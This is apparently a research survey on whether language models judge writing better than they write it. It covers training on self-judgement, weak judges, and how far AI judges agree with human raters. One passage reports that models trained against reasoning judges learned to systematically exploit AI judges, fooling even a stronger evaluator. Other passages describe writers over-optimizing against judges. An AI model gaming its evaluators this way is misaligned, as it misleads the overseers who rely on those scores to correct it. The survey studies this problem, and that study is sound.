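A positive gap suggests an inexpensive way to improve a model's writing, which is to train the model on its own judgements of its drafts. Motwani and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of this method, a small training step raises average quality in proportion to the gap. But training also changes the drafts, which changes the gap. The drafts may become so similar in quality that choosing between them no longer helps, or the model may lose the ability to tell better drafts from worse ones. The model may also learn to produce faults that it mistakes for merits when judging, in which case the gap turns negative and further training makes the writing worse.

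Their own method, Rubric Curriculum RL, is designed to avoid all three. A frozen copy of the untrained Qwen3-4B acted as the judge. For each prompt, the model in training wrote eight stories, the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was its share of wins. Training started with one criterion, whether the story did what the prompt asked. The researchers added another every 100 steps, moving through plot, character and tension to originality, until there were 13. The newest criterion always carried half the weight.

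Three professional annotators then read 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each story. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each chose at random. The preference was weaker on individual qualities, ranging from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity, and the annotators did not systematically favour longer stories.

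This is the best evidence so far that a small model's judgement of fiction agrees at least partly with people's. If the judge had been no better than chance at picking stories that people like, training on its choices should not have produced such stories. However, the researchers wrote the 13 criteria the judge used, so the result doesn't show how well the model would judge fiction without them.

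AI judges agreed less about the improvement. On a public creative-writing test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's story in 69.3% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 in 59.2%. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored each story separately against a rubric, the trained model averaged 40.0 and the untrained model 40.8, so those scores alone would have shown no benefit from training.

#### Fixed checklists and pairwise comparison

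The usual alternative is to give each story an absolute score against a complete, fixed checklist. With that reward, the win rate over the untrained model levelled off early, at roughly 55% to 65%, while the new method reached about 75% by step 1,300. The methods differ in two ways, which Motwani and colleagues tested separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 judged the trained model's story better than the untrained model's.

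| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, fixed checklist | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added one by one | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Pairwise comparison, fixed checklist | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Pairwise comparison, criteria added one by one | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain came from comparing stories in pairs. Adding criteria gradually didn't improve absolute scoring, but it brought a further 1 to 4 points when the judge compared stories. The order of the criteria didn't seem to matter much, since three random orders reached between 73.9% and 81.0% on FictionBench. The plateau therefore mainly affects absolute scoring against a fixed checklist, because a fixed checklist did reasonably well when the judge used it to compare stories.

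One reason pairwise comparison slows over-optimization is that absolute scores can saturate. Once most stories score near the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish them, and the model has nothing to learn from. In pairwise comparison, stories always win half the time on average, so a trick that every draft uses gives no advantage. Comparison can't prevent over-optimization, though, because a draft can still win with a trick that only some drafts use.

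During 200 steps of training on one criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then fell. With gradual criteria, training moves to another criterion near that peak, which keeps the early benefit and avoids some of the later decline.

Training on the fixed checklist visibly damaged the model's stories. One has a meaningless string of symbols in the middle of its first sentence. The stories also repeated phrases more often than those of the untrained model, whereas the new method reduced repetition. The checklist-trained model's word choice became less varied too, which leaves a judge less to choose between when comparing drafts. Its entropy, a measure of that variety, fell to 73% of the starting value, compared with 93% under the new method.

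Pairwise comparison helped less with health advice, which Motwani and colleagues tested on a benchmark of medical conversations. Absolute scores against a fixed checklist improved the base model's result by 8.3%. Adding criteria one by one raised the improvement to 13.4%, and adding pairwise comparison raised it to 14.6%. Whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects has a fairly definite answer, so an absolute score already captures most of the information, while it is easier to judge whether a story's plot is compelling by comparing it with another story.

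Larger models gained more from training on their own judgements. The win rate against the same model without this training rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. This is consistent with the gap between judging and writing widening with scale, though larger models may also learn more from any given reward.

#### How quickly a weak judge fails

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found that a small model's judgement stopped being useful much sooner. They also trained Qwen3 8B to write short stories, to compare how much a weak judge and an expert could improve its writing. A stronger AI, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the expert. Training directly on Opus's scores raised the stories' average by 39 points out of 100, which the researchers treated as the most that training could achieve.

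Training on Qwen3-8B's own scores recovered 8% of that gain, or about 3 points. After that, the weak judge's scores kept rising while the expert's fell. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research on AI alignment and Claude Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Training on Haiku 4.5's own scores recovered 39% of a possible 18-point gain, or about 7 points. Haiku 4.5 is probably a better judge than Qwen3-8B, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a stronger judge.

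Both percentages make the weak judge look better than it would on its own, because the researchers consulted the expert every 50 to 100 steps and stopped when the expert's scores began to drop. A developer who relied on the weak judge alone would have seen only rising scores and continued.

The weak judges' scores correlated with the expert's at the start. By an argument similar to that of Motwani and colleagues, a positive correlation should be enough for a small training step to help. But the correlation fell during training because the writer moved towards stories on which the weak judge and the expert disagreed. A judge's agreement with an expert on ordinary drafts therefore doesn't fully predict how reliable it will remain as a training signal.

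Qwen's judgement supported more than 1,000 steps of improvement in one experiment but only a few hundred in the other. Ye and Benton's weak judge gave absolute scores in response to one general prompt, while the judge in the longer run compared stories on specific criteria that changed over time. The table above suggests that comparing stories instead of giving them absolute scores accounts for much of the difference. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different stories, training settings and final judges.

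#### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton then tried to improve the weak judge with feedback from the expert, updating the judge as the writer changed. Turning the feedback into a rubric for the judge's prompt recovered about 35% of the possible gain on stories, most of it in the first round. On research plans, rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

Retraining the judge worked much better. When the judge learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments, the writer recovered the entire gain with about a third as many expert assessments as direct training needed, and about 80% of the gain with a twentieth as many. When the judge learned from the same number of assessments but only from their scores, the writer over-optimized against it within 200 steps after every update.

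In one version, the weak judge saw only the expert's comments on each story, not the scores, and the writer did as well as when the judge saw both. This result bears on critique as well as discrimination, because another judge appears to learn something from a critic's reasons that it does not learn from the scores, perhaps because many explanations fit a score of 62 and the judge may learn the wrong one.

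The judge that learned from comments also wrote out an assessment before giving its score, while the judge that learned from scores produced a number directly. Writing out reasons may itself make a judge harder to fool, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from comments. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between identical runs.

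A writer that recovers the whole gain satisfies Claude Opus, but it may not write well. Even training directly on Opus's scores eventually led the writer to produce near-identical outputs, and the researchers had to choose by hand when to stop. Opus was more robust than the weak judge, but the writer could still over-optimize for its scores.

#### High scores from judges that reason

Models that reason at length before answering are better judges on many tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against such judges and against ordinary ones, then used a separate, stronger judge to score the results. The models trained against reasoning judges scored highly. Giving the ordinary judges rubrics written by the stronger judge did not produce equally high scores.

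When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that the models had learned to exploit AI judges systematically instead of becoming more helpful. The exploit worked on the stronger judge as well as on the one used in training, so the high scores reflected a weakness that the judges shared.

This undermines the common safeguard of training against one AI judge and testing with another. The second judge protects only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Ye and Benton used the same model as expert and final marker, so their experiment could not reveal mistakes that the two roles shared. Motwani and colleagues used three AI judges from different companies, which is better, but the human annotators' preference is much stronger evidence that the stories had improved.

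## How closely do AI judges agree with people?

On some tasks, an AI judge agrees with a group of people about as well as one member of the group does, but on others it does barely better than chance. Agreement tends to be highest on questions that can be answered by checking a source text, such as whether a summary contradicts an article. It is lowest on creative writing from which researchers have removed the obvious errors. Several of the gap measurements, including Motwani and colleagues' measurement for fiction, used an AI judge instead of human raters, so how far to trust them depends partly on how well the judge agrees with people on that task.

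The judges in the studies below date from 2023 to the first half of 2026, so the strongest current models are not among them.

### Summaries

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgements of 11 models, mostly from 2024, with human labels from 20 existing datasets, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement on yes-or-no and similar labels, and Spearman's correlation for graded scores. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the judge and the people rank all items in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Where several people had rated each item, they also calculated how well a single rater agreed with the combined verdict of all the raters.

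The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), which had the best averages.

| What people rated | Measure | GPT-4o | A single rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary is factually consistent (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Whether a reply fits a phone conversation (Switchboard) | Correlation | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Quality of chatbot replies (Persona Chat) | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.61 |
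| Quality of chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | Correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o came within 0.03 of a single rater on both summary datasets. The figures for single raters are a little too high, because each rater's own marks are part of the combined verdict. On a third set of summaries, SummEval, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.54 for the open model Mixtral-8x22B (2024). So a judge that does well on one collection of news summaries may do poorly on another, and the model with the best average isn't always the best choice for a particular dataset.

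A correlation over all summaries can also hide failures on the poor ones, which are what a supervisor most needs to find. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined this with SummEval in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. Crowd workers and three developers who had built summarization systems and published papers about them had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Li and colleagues treated the three developers' ratings as correct, and counted a summary as unacceptable on a quality if it scored 3 or less.

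| Quality | Unacceptable summaries | GPT-4's flags that were right | Unacceptable summaries GPT-4 flagged | Crowd workers' flags that were right | Unacceptable summaries crowd workers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 79% | 48% | 46% | 22% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 65% | 71% | 8% | 17% |
| Fluency | 7% | 52% | 43% | 9% | 30% |
| Relevance | 21% | 44% | 69% | 24% | 17% |

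GPT-4 (2023) did best on consistency, the easiest of the four qualities to check. Out of 1,000 summaries, about 96 would contradict or go beyond the article. GPT-4 would flag about 105 summaries, including 68 of those 96, and miss the other 28.

The crowd workers did far worse. On every quality, the share of their flags that were right was close to what random flagging would give, which is the share of summaries that are unacceptable. GPT-4 was a better substitute for the developers than the crowd workers were, so agreement with people depends heavily on which people are used for the comparison.

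Averaging the scores of three strong judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet (2024) and Llama 3 70B (2024), improved agreement with the developers slightly, partly because the judges had different weaknesses. GPT-4 marked down very short summaries and Llama marked down long ones. Several judges also scored qualities they had not been asked about, for example by giving a low mark for coherence to a well-organised summary that contained a false statement. The developers also made errors in some of the cases that Li and colleagues read, accepting text with spelling mistakes as fluent when the judges had flagged the mistakes.

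#### Overlap bias

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine AI judges choose between a human summary and a machine summary of the same article. The judges were small models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with 1 billion to about 12 billion parameters. Both summaries were about 100 words long, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted a choice only if the judge picked the same summary both times, and otherwise recorded a tie.

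Judges rarely chose the human summary. When the two summaries had few words and short phrases in common, most judges often preferred the machine summary. As this overlap increased, they called ties instead. For example, Mistral 7B chose the machine summary less than a quarter of the time once the overlap score, which runs from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.5.

The trend by itself is not surprising, because a judge has little reason to prefer one of two summaries that share most of their phrases. The judges' preference when the summaries differed a lot is more informative, because they could have favored either one and nearly always chose the machine's.

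Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the machine summaries may simply have been better. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the judges also favoured summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters. The judges may have given the most weight to fluency, on which model summaries beat human ones in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They may also have had the same preference for model-written text as other AI judges.

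These studies all used general summaries. With a topic-based summary, the judge must also decide whether each point belongs to the topic, and GPT-4's flags were most often wrong when they concerned relevance.

### Helpful replies

GPT-4o's weakest results in the JUDGE-BENCH table are for chatbot replies. People agreed with each other fairly well about these replies, so differences in taste alone don't explain the low scores. All the models did poorly at judging whether a reply was engaging. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.01 on the safety of medical replies, but the models often gave an explanation instead of a label on this task, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ones.

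Judges did much better when they only had to decide which of two replies followed an instruction. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on ordinary pairs, but it fell to 0.58 on pairs designed to mislead a judge. Mixtral-8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Agreement on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do during training, once a model has learned to write replies that look good.

On the graded datasets, every judge also agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up, though Bavaresco and colleagues call this speculative.

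#### Essays and biology answers

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, compared an AI judge with non-experts, using expert marks as the standard. The AI judge, GPT-4.1 (2025), marked argumentative essays by American pupils and answers to specialised biology questions. Two or three experts had marked each essay from 1 to 6, and three biologists with doctorates had marked each biology answer. The non-experts were three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants for the biology.

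On the essays, the non-experts' marks differed from the experts' by 16% of the scale on average. GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower, a statistically significant difference. On biology, the non-experts' error was 14%, and GPT-4.1's was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 also used less than a thousandth as much time and money. With only three people per task, the comparison is a pilot, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would agree with an expert as closely as another expert would.

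Dev and colleagues got these results by giving the model the same marking guide that the people used. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the guide into weighted sub-criteria or having software optimise the instructions, mostly made the marks worse.

#### Long reports

Most tests of AI judges use replies no longer than a few hundred words. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built LongJudgeBench, whose texts average more than 9,000 tokens, or several thousand words. It contains research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, worked answers to problems and creative writing, all with expert judgements.

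Long replies can mislead an AI judge by covering many topics. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in any direction. The reply was a report of about 12,000 tokens on software and background, with only a few sentences on the molecules' direction. Qwen3-Max (2025) gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

On one set of 200 such reports, judges with a marking guide put pairs of reports in the same order as the experts 71% of the time, up from 55% without one, averaged over all the judges. When judges had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct, giving them the right answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 82%. On creative writing, where no reference answer exists, a guide made almost no difference, with an average of 57.7% without it and 57.8% with it. Help thus makes AI judges reliable mostly when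 it lets them check the work instead of judging its quality.

### Creative writing

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) took their labels from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Their test has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt. To make votes a better measure of quality, they kept only pairs in which the later story clearly had more votes, since earlier stories have longer to collect them. They also balanced the lengths, because the longer story had won 65% of the time.

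Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) was the best judge without special training, picking the story with more votes in 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 (both 2025) reached 71% and 70%, while Llama 3.1 8B (2024) reached 58%. The best reward models, trained on 43,827 earlier pairs from the same forum, reached 78% despite being much smaller than Claude.

Some of that advantage is probably specific to Reddit users' tastes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also reflect humour, timing and an author's reputation. They tried their best reward model on five other tests of writing quality, which mostly compare edited drafts of model-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

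They also tested the reward model on new stories. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 people compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. People chose the higher-scoring story 56% of the time, which is a weak result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories. Either the stories hardly differed in quality, or much of what the reward model had learned from human stories did not apply to them. In a July 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

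#### WritingPreferenceBench

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test taste separately from error detection. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, including poems, stories, speeches and advertisements. Twenty models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed any with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored each text from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Since one annotator in three may have disagreed, even a careful human reader would not score 100%.

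Three reward models that write out their reasoning averaged 64.6% over both languages, against 52.7% for four reward models that only output a score. The best-known comparison is 81.8% against 52.7%, but those numbers are not comparable because the 81.8% is one reasoning model's result in English.

| Type of judge | Number of models | Average, both languages | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
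| Reward models that only output a score | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% | 81.8% |
| General models used as judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

The general judges differed widely, although Ying and colleagues describe their overall 53.9% as indistinguishable from chance. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro (2025) reached 68.7% in English and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 65.7%. A judge that guessed on 1,200 pairs would seldom get above 53%, so some judges pick up part of what the annotators valued. Others, such as Qwen-3-235B (2025) at 46.4%, agreed with the annotators slightly less than half the time.

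The claim that larger reward models are no better should also be treated with caution, because it rests largely on one 27-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B. Its English results match those of a different model, AceMath-7B, in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would hardly ever match so closely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. In Chinese, where the two models' results do differ, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 51.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored 52.0%. That is only one comparison, and among the reasoning models, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

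Ying and colleagues also stress how much a judge's accuracy varies between genres. In Chinese poetry alone, the accuracy of reward models ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%. Nearly all the figures for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the category has only 11 pairs. The extremes would then be 2 and 9 correct out of 11. A judge that guessed at random would often score below 40% or above 60% on so few pairs. In English scripts, 13 of the 14 general judges preferred the text that the annotators had ranked lower on more than half the pairs. This result is harder to dismiss, although it also seems to come from a small sample of 23 pairs. It means that the judges share some preference in scripts that these annotators did not.

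#### Newer judges on the same pairs

Chen and colleagues included 526 of these pairs in LongJudgeBench and tested newer models, including GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (all 2026). Without a marking guide, agreement ranged from 51% to 64%. The best judge was Qwen3-32B (2025), one of the smaller models tested, and GPT-5.2 (2025) reached only 53%. The tests used different instructions and samples of pairs, so we can't tell from the scores whether judges have got worse since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nothing in them suggests that judges' judgement of writing has improved along with their other abilities.

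Several differences could explain why judges reach 73% on LitBench but mostly stay below 65% here. LitBench includes clumsy stories alongside good ones, so a judge can get many pairs right by spotting confused writing. Its stories were also written by people, while the texts in WritingPreferenceBench were written by models. Bavaresco and colleagues found that judges agree with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text. Model-written texts may also be so alike that people find them hard to tell apart too. In best-of-N sampling and in training, judges have to choose between model-written texts, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

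They also bear on the GD gap in fiction. Suppose that one model's stories are truly better in 70% of pairs, and that a judge is right 57% of the time, which is what GPT-5.2 managed on these pairs with a marking guide. If its errors are random, the win rate it reports will be:

0.70 × 0.57 + 0.30 × 0.43 = 0.53

A noisy judge would make a real improvement look small. In the training experiment by Motwani and colleagues, however, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69% of the time, close to the human annotators' 70.5%. Random errors can't explain a figure that high. GPT-5.2 must either have judged those stories much more accurately, perhaps because the differences were larger, or have systematically favored the trained model's style. The human annotators' preference supports the first explanation for the trained model's stories, but not for the stories that the small models chose from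 their own drafts.

### How far a judge agrees with itself

A judge that gives different answers to the same question can't agree closely with anyone. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, score replies to 5,000 prompts. Each judge scored every reply ten times, with the usual randomness in its output. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most common score for a reply 70–80% of the time, while the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time.

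The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, so even replies that had lost a comparison often got 7 or 8 out of 10. With five possible scores, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the reply GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in another 42%. These figures show how coarse the scores are, but they don't measure how well the scores match people's.

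Setting the randomness to zero makes a judge repeat itself, but it only hides the uncertainty. Girrbach and colleagues instead used the probabilities behind the answer:

score = sum of (each possible mark × the probability the model gives it)

A judge's score can be an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If it gives a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, the reply scores 8.4, whereas ordinary sampling would produce 8 on some runs and 9 on others. Scoring this way raised average accuracy on paired replies by up to 5 points for some judges. Saunders and colleagues' critiqueability score works similarly.

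When a judge compares two texts, it can also contradict itself if someone swaps their order. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened on the creative writing pairs. A judge that always picks the text in the same position is right in one order and wrong in the other, so such pairs contribute exactly half a point each to its agreement. This makes it possible to work out how often the judge was right when order made no difference:

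agreement on stable pairs = (overall agreement − ½ × share reversed) / (1 − share reversed)

The last column of the table applies this formula, assuming that ties and unusable answers were rare.

| Judge | Released | Agreement with annotators | Verdicts reversed by swapping | Agreement on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 2025 | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 2025 | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
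| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2026 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but one of the least accurate, so consistency does not guarantee agreement with people. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changed on most pairs when their order was swapped. Where the verdict stayed the same, it matched the annotators' 72% of the time, though those were probably the easier pairs. Someone using this judge could run each pair in both orders, accept the verdicts that stay the same, and send the rest to a person. This would help little with GPT-5.2, whose stable verdicts were hardly better than its unstable ones.

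### Do stated reasons make a judge more accurate?

Requiring a model to explain its verdict before giving it often improves the verdict on mathematics and code, but the evidence on writing is mixed.

The case for reasoning depends on one of the three reasoning reward models in WritingPreferenceBench. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.3% in Chinese and 81.8% in English, while RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size from the same series, scored 50.3% and 56.8%. Both reason before they answer, so the presence of reasoning can't explain the difference. Their starting models differ, and that may matter more. The third model, with 14 billion parameters, scored about 62.5% in both languages, and a reward model without reasoning matched it in English.

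Among the general judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy (0.08). OpenAI's o3 (2025), which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English, 20 points below Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not. But these models differ in many other ways, so a better test is to turn reasoning on and off in the same model. For Qwen3-32B, this made a difference of 2.3 points on writing, which could be chance with 526 pairs. Across all of LongJudgeBench, reasoning lowered the model's average from 57.6% to 52.5%. Bavaresco and colleagues also found no reliable gain from asking judges to reason step by step.

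LitBench is the only study here in which giving reasons clearly made judges less accurate. Fein and colleagues trained some reward models to name the better story directly and others to write a rationale first. The direct models reached 78% accuracy, and those that wrote rationales reached 72%. But the rationales they were trained on came from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the Reddit votes only 70% of the time as a judge. The trained models may have learned GPT-4.1's mistakes along with its way of arguing about stories. Ye and Benton's judge, by contrast, learned more from comments than from scores, but those comments came from the same model that set the standard. The source of the reasons may therefore matter more than whether a judge writes any.

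#### What this says about the CD gap

None of these results measures the CD gap. They compare discrimination with and without written reasons, and in both cases the researchers scored only the verdict. A judge that picked the better story but gave a bad reason would still be marked correct.

Writing out a criticism, which could make the gap negative by helping a model judge, seems to help only slightly or unreliably on judged-quality tasks, at least for the judges tested. LitBench's 6-point drop is consistent with a model responding to qualities it can't put into words, which would make the gap positive, but borrowed rationales would produce the same drop.

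Fein and colleagues also checked whether the content of an explanation predicted a correct verdict. Judges were right about 15% more often when they discussed the plot, but most other features had little connection with accuracy. The explanations would therefore have given a supervisor little help in deciding which verdicts to trust. The judges were still right about 70% of the time, so the features the researchers counted did not capture much of what made the verdicts accurate.

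## What counts as a correct discrimination when raters disagree?

Critiques that make the same complaint can receive different verdicts, as a published sample from Saunders and colleagues shows. The question asks what is strange about a short story, and the model answers only that the story is about a world with an eighth day. In four of its six critiques, the model complains that the answer leaves out the Transitioners. "The answer could mention the Transitioners" was accepted as helpful, but "The answer should mention the Transitioners" and two other versions of the complaint were rejected. The same person probably gave all four verdicts, because raters saw the critiques of an answer together.

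The rater may have had a reason, since "could" claims less than "should". But the rater also accepted a critique that used "should", about people who don't live in all eight days, so the wording alone doesn't explain the verdicts. The model's helpfulness scores for the four critiques ranged only from 0.71 to 0.74. Its discriminator gave a 36% probability that the answer had a flaw. We can't judge that prediction without first deciding whether leaving out the Transitioners is a flaw.

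Raters also often disagree with each other. OpenAI's raters agreed about 75% of the time when they compared two answers, and no more often when they judged which of two critiques was more helpful. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 75% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5.

### Two readings of 75% agreement

Suppose that every pair of summaries has a truly better one, and that raters sometimes miss it, independently of each other. Call this the one-truth reading. If each rater is right with probability r, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

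r² + (1 − r)² = 0.75, which gives r ≈ 0.854

A perfect judge would match any one rater only 85% of the time. Raters' errors also pull every measured win rate towards one half:

measured win rate = 0.5 + (2r − 1) × (true win rate − 0.5)

The factor 2r − 1 is 0.71, which shrinks the measured CD gap without changing its sign. A true gap of 5 points would show up as about 3.5 points.

Suppose instead that raters all agree on half the pairs and split evenly on the other half. This also produces 75% agreement, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But here no judge can match raters more than 75% of the time, since any choice on an evenly split pair matches only half of them. No rater has made a mistake, and half the pairs have no correct answer. A measured gap of 5 points would be the average of a 10-point gap on the agreed pairs and no gap on the rest. A researcher who assumed independent errors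 would divide the 5 points by 0.71 and report a gap of 7 points, which is wrong for both groups of pairs.

In the split reading, human agreement limits how well an AI judge can do, but in the one-truth reading, a judge can match people much better than they match each other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with the average of 16 experts than the experts' scores did with one another. The judge's correlation with that average reached 0.915 for the quality of a response's justification. The reported p-values suggest that each correlation is based on only about ten items, so the correlations are imprecise.

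The comparison is also unfair to the experts, because an average of 16 people contains much less error than one person's score. In the one-truth reading, a judge exactly as accurate as one rater will match the majority of ten raters 85% of the time, while two raters match each other 75% of the time, so the judge will look more accurate than the raters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found this effect in real data. On one rubric, AI judges seemed to beat human agreement when the researchers compared the judges with the average of three raters but the raters with each other. When both comparisons used the same kind of reference, the judges reached 88% of the human level on that rubric, and 58% and 66% on two more subjective ones.

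### Telling the readings apart

Two or three ratings per pair can't distinguish the readings. With three, all the raters would agree on 62.5% of pairs under either reading. The expected results first differ with four raters, and the difference is large with ten. OpenAI generally gave 5% of its tasks to ten raters each, which would be enough ratings per item to distinguish the readings.

Asking the same people to rate again later, without reminding them of their earlier verdicts, can help explain a disagreement in a way that vote counts can't. An even split may come from stable tastes, in which case each person will choose the same way again, or from everyone finding both answers equally acceptable and picking one at random. The table gives the expected results for ten raters, calculated for pure cases that all have 75% agreement between people.

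| Explanation | Votes of 10–0 | Votes of 9–1 or 8–2 | Votes of 7–3 or closer | Same person, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One truth, with independent errors | 21% | 62% | 17% | 75% |
| Half the pairs split by stable tastes | 50% | 5% | 45% | 100% |
| Half the pairs split by random choice | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges. One AI judge gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, while different AI judges agreed 76% of the time. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from lasting differences between the judges rather than randomness within each one. These differences need not be differences in taste, though, because a person who has misunderstood the instructions will also misunderstand them the second time.

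Some lasting differences between raters are easy to remove. A strict rater may give every summary one mark less than a lenient rater but rank the summaries identically. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate each summary's quality and each rater's strictness separately, from the marks that three experts and five crowd workers gave to the 1,600 SummEval summaries. The model can correct for strictness, but it treats all eight raters as measuring the same quality. That is doubtful for SummEval, because the crowd workers' flags for poor summaries matched the experts' barely better than chance.

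Real errors probably cluster on difficult items, which makes the readings harder to tell apart. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people on text-labelling tasks. In the more reliable datasets, the models matched a held-out human label about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts that divided the other people. The models also disagreed with each other much more on the divisive texts. If errors fell at random, people's disagreement about a text would not predict disagreement among the models.

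The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the labelling instructions. But raters could also disagree about a text because its correct label is hard to find. Votes alone can't distinguish such a text from one that has no correct label. Giving raters more time or information might distinguish them, because disagreement should shrink if a correct label exists.

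### Errors that raters share

Under both readings so far, a label is correct if all the raters agree on it. That fails when they share a blind spot, and adding more raters with the same blind spot only makes the wrong label look more certain.

Shared errors can also reverse the sign of a gap, which independent errors can't do as long as raters are right more often than not. Suppose that 40% of pairs consist of a fluent summary with a wrong date and a plain, correct one, and that every rater prefers the fluent summary. On those pairs, the discriminator picks the correct summary 70% of the time and critiques lead to it 50% of the time, while on all other pairs they do equally well. The discriminator is then more accurate overall by 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points. But raters will count its choices on the affected pairs as right only 30% of the time, against 50% for critiques, so it will appear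 to be 8 points less accurate. With two drafts per question, the CD gap is half the difference in accuracy, so a true gap of +4 points would be measured as −4.

Raters can reach high agreement by consistently applying rules that measure the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who wanted to classify television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers put so much effort into rules that raters would apply consistently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have agreed with that classification, even though the raters agreed with each other.

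### Majority labels

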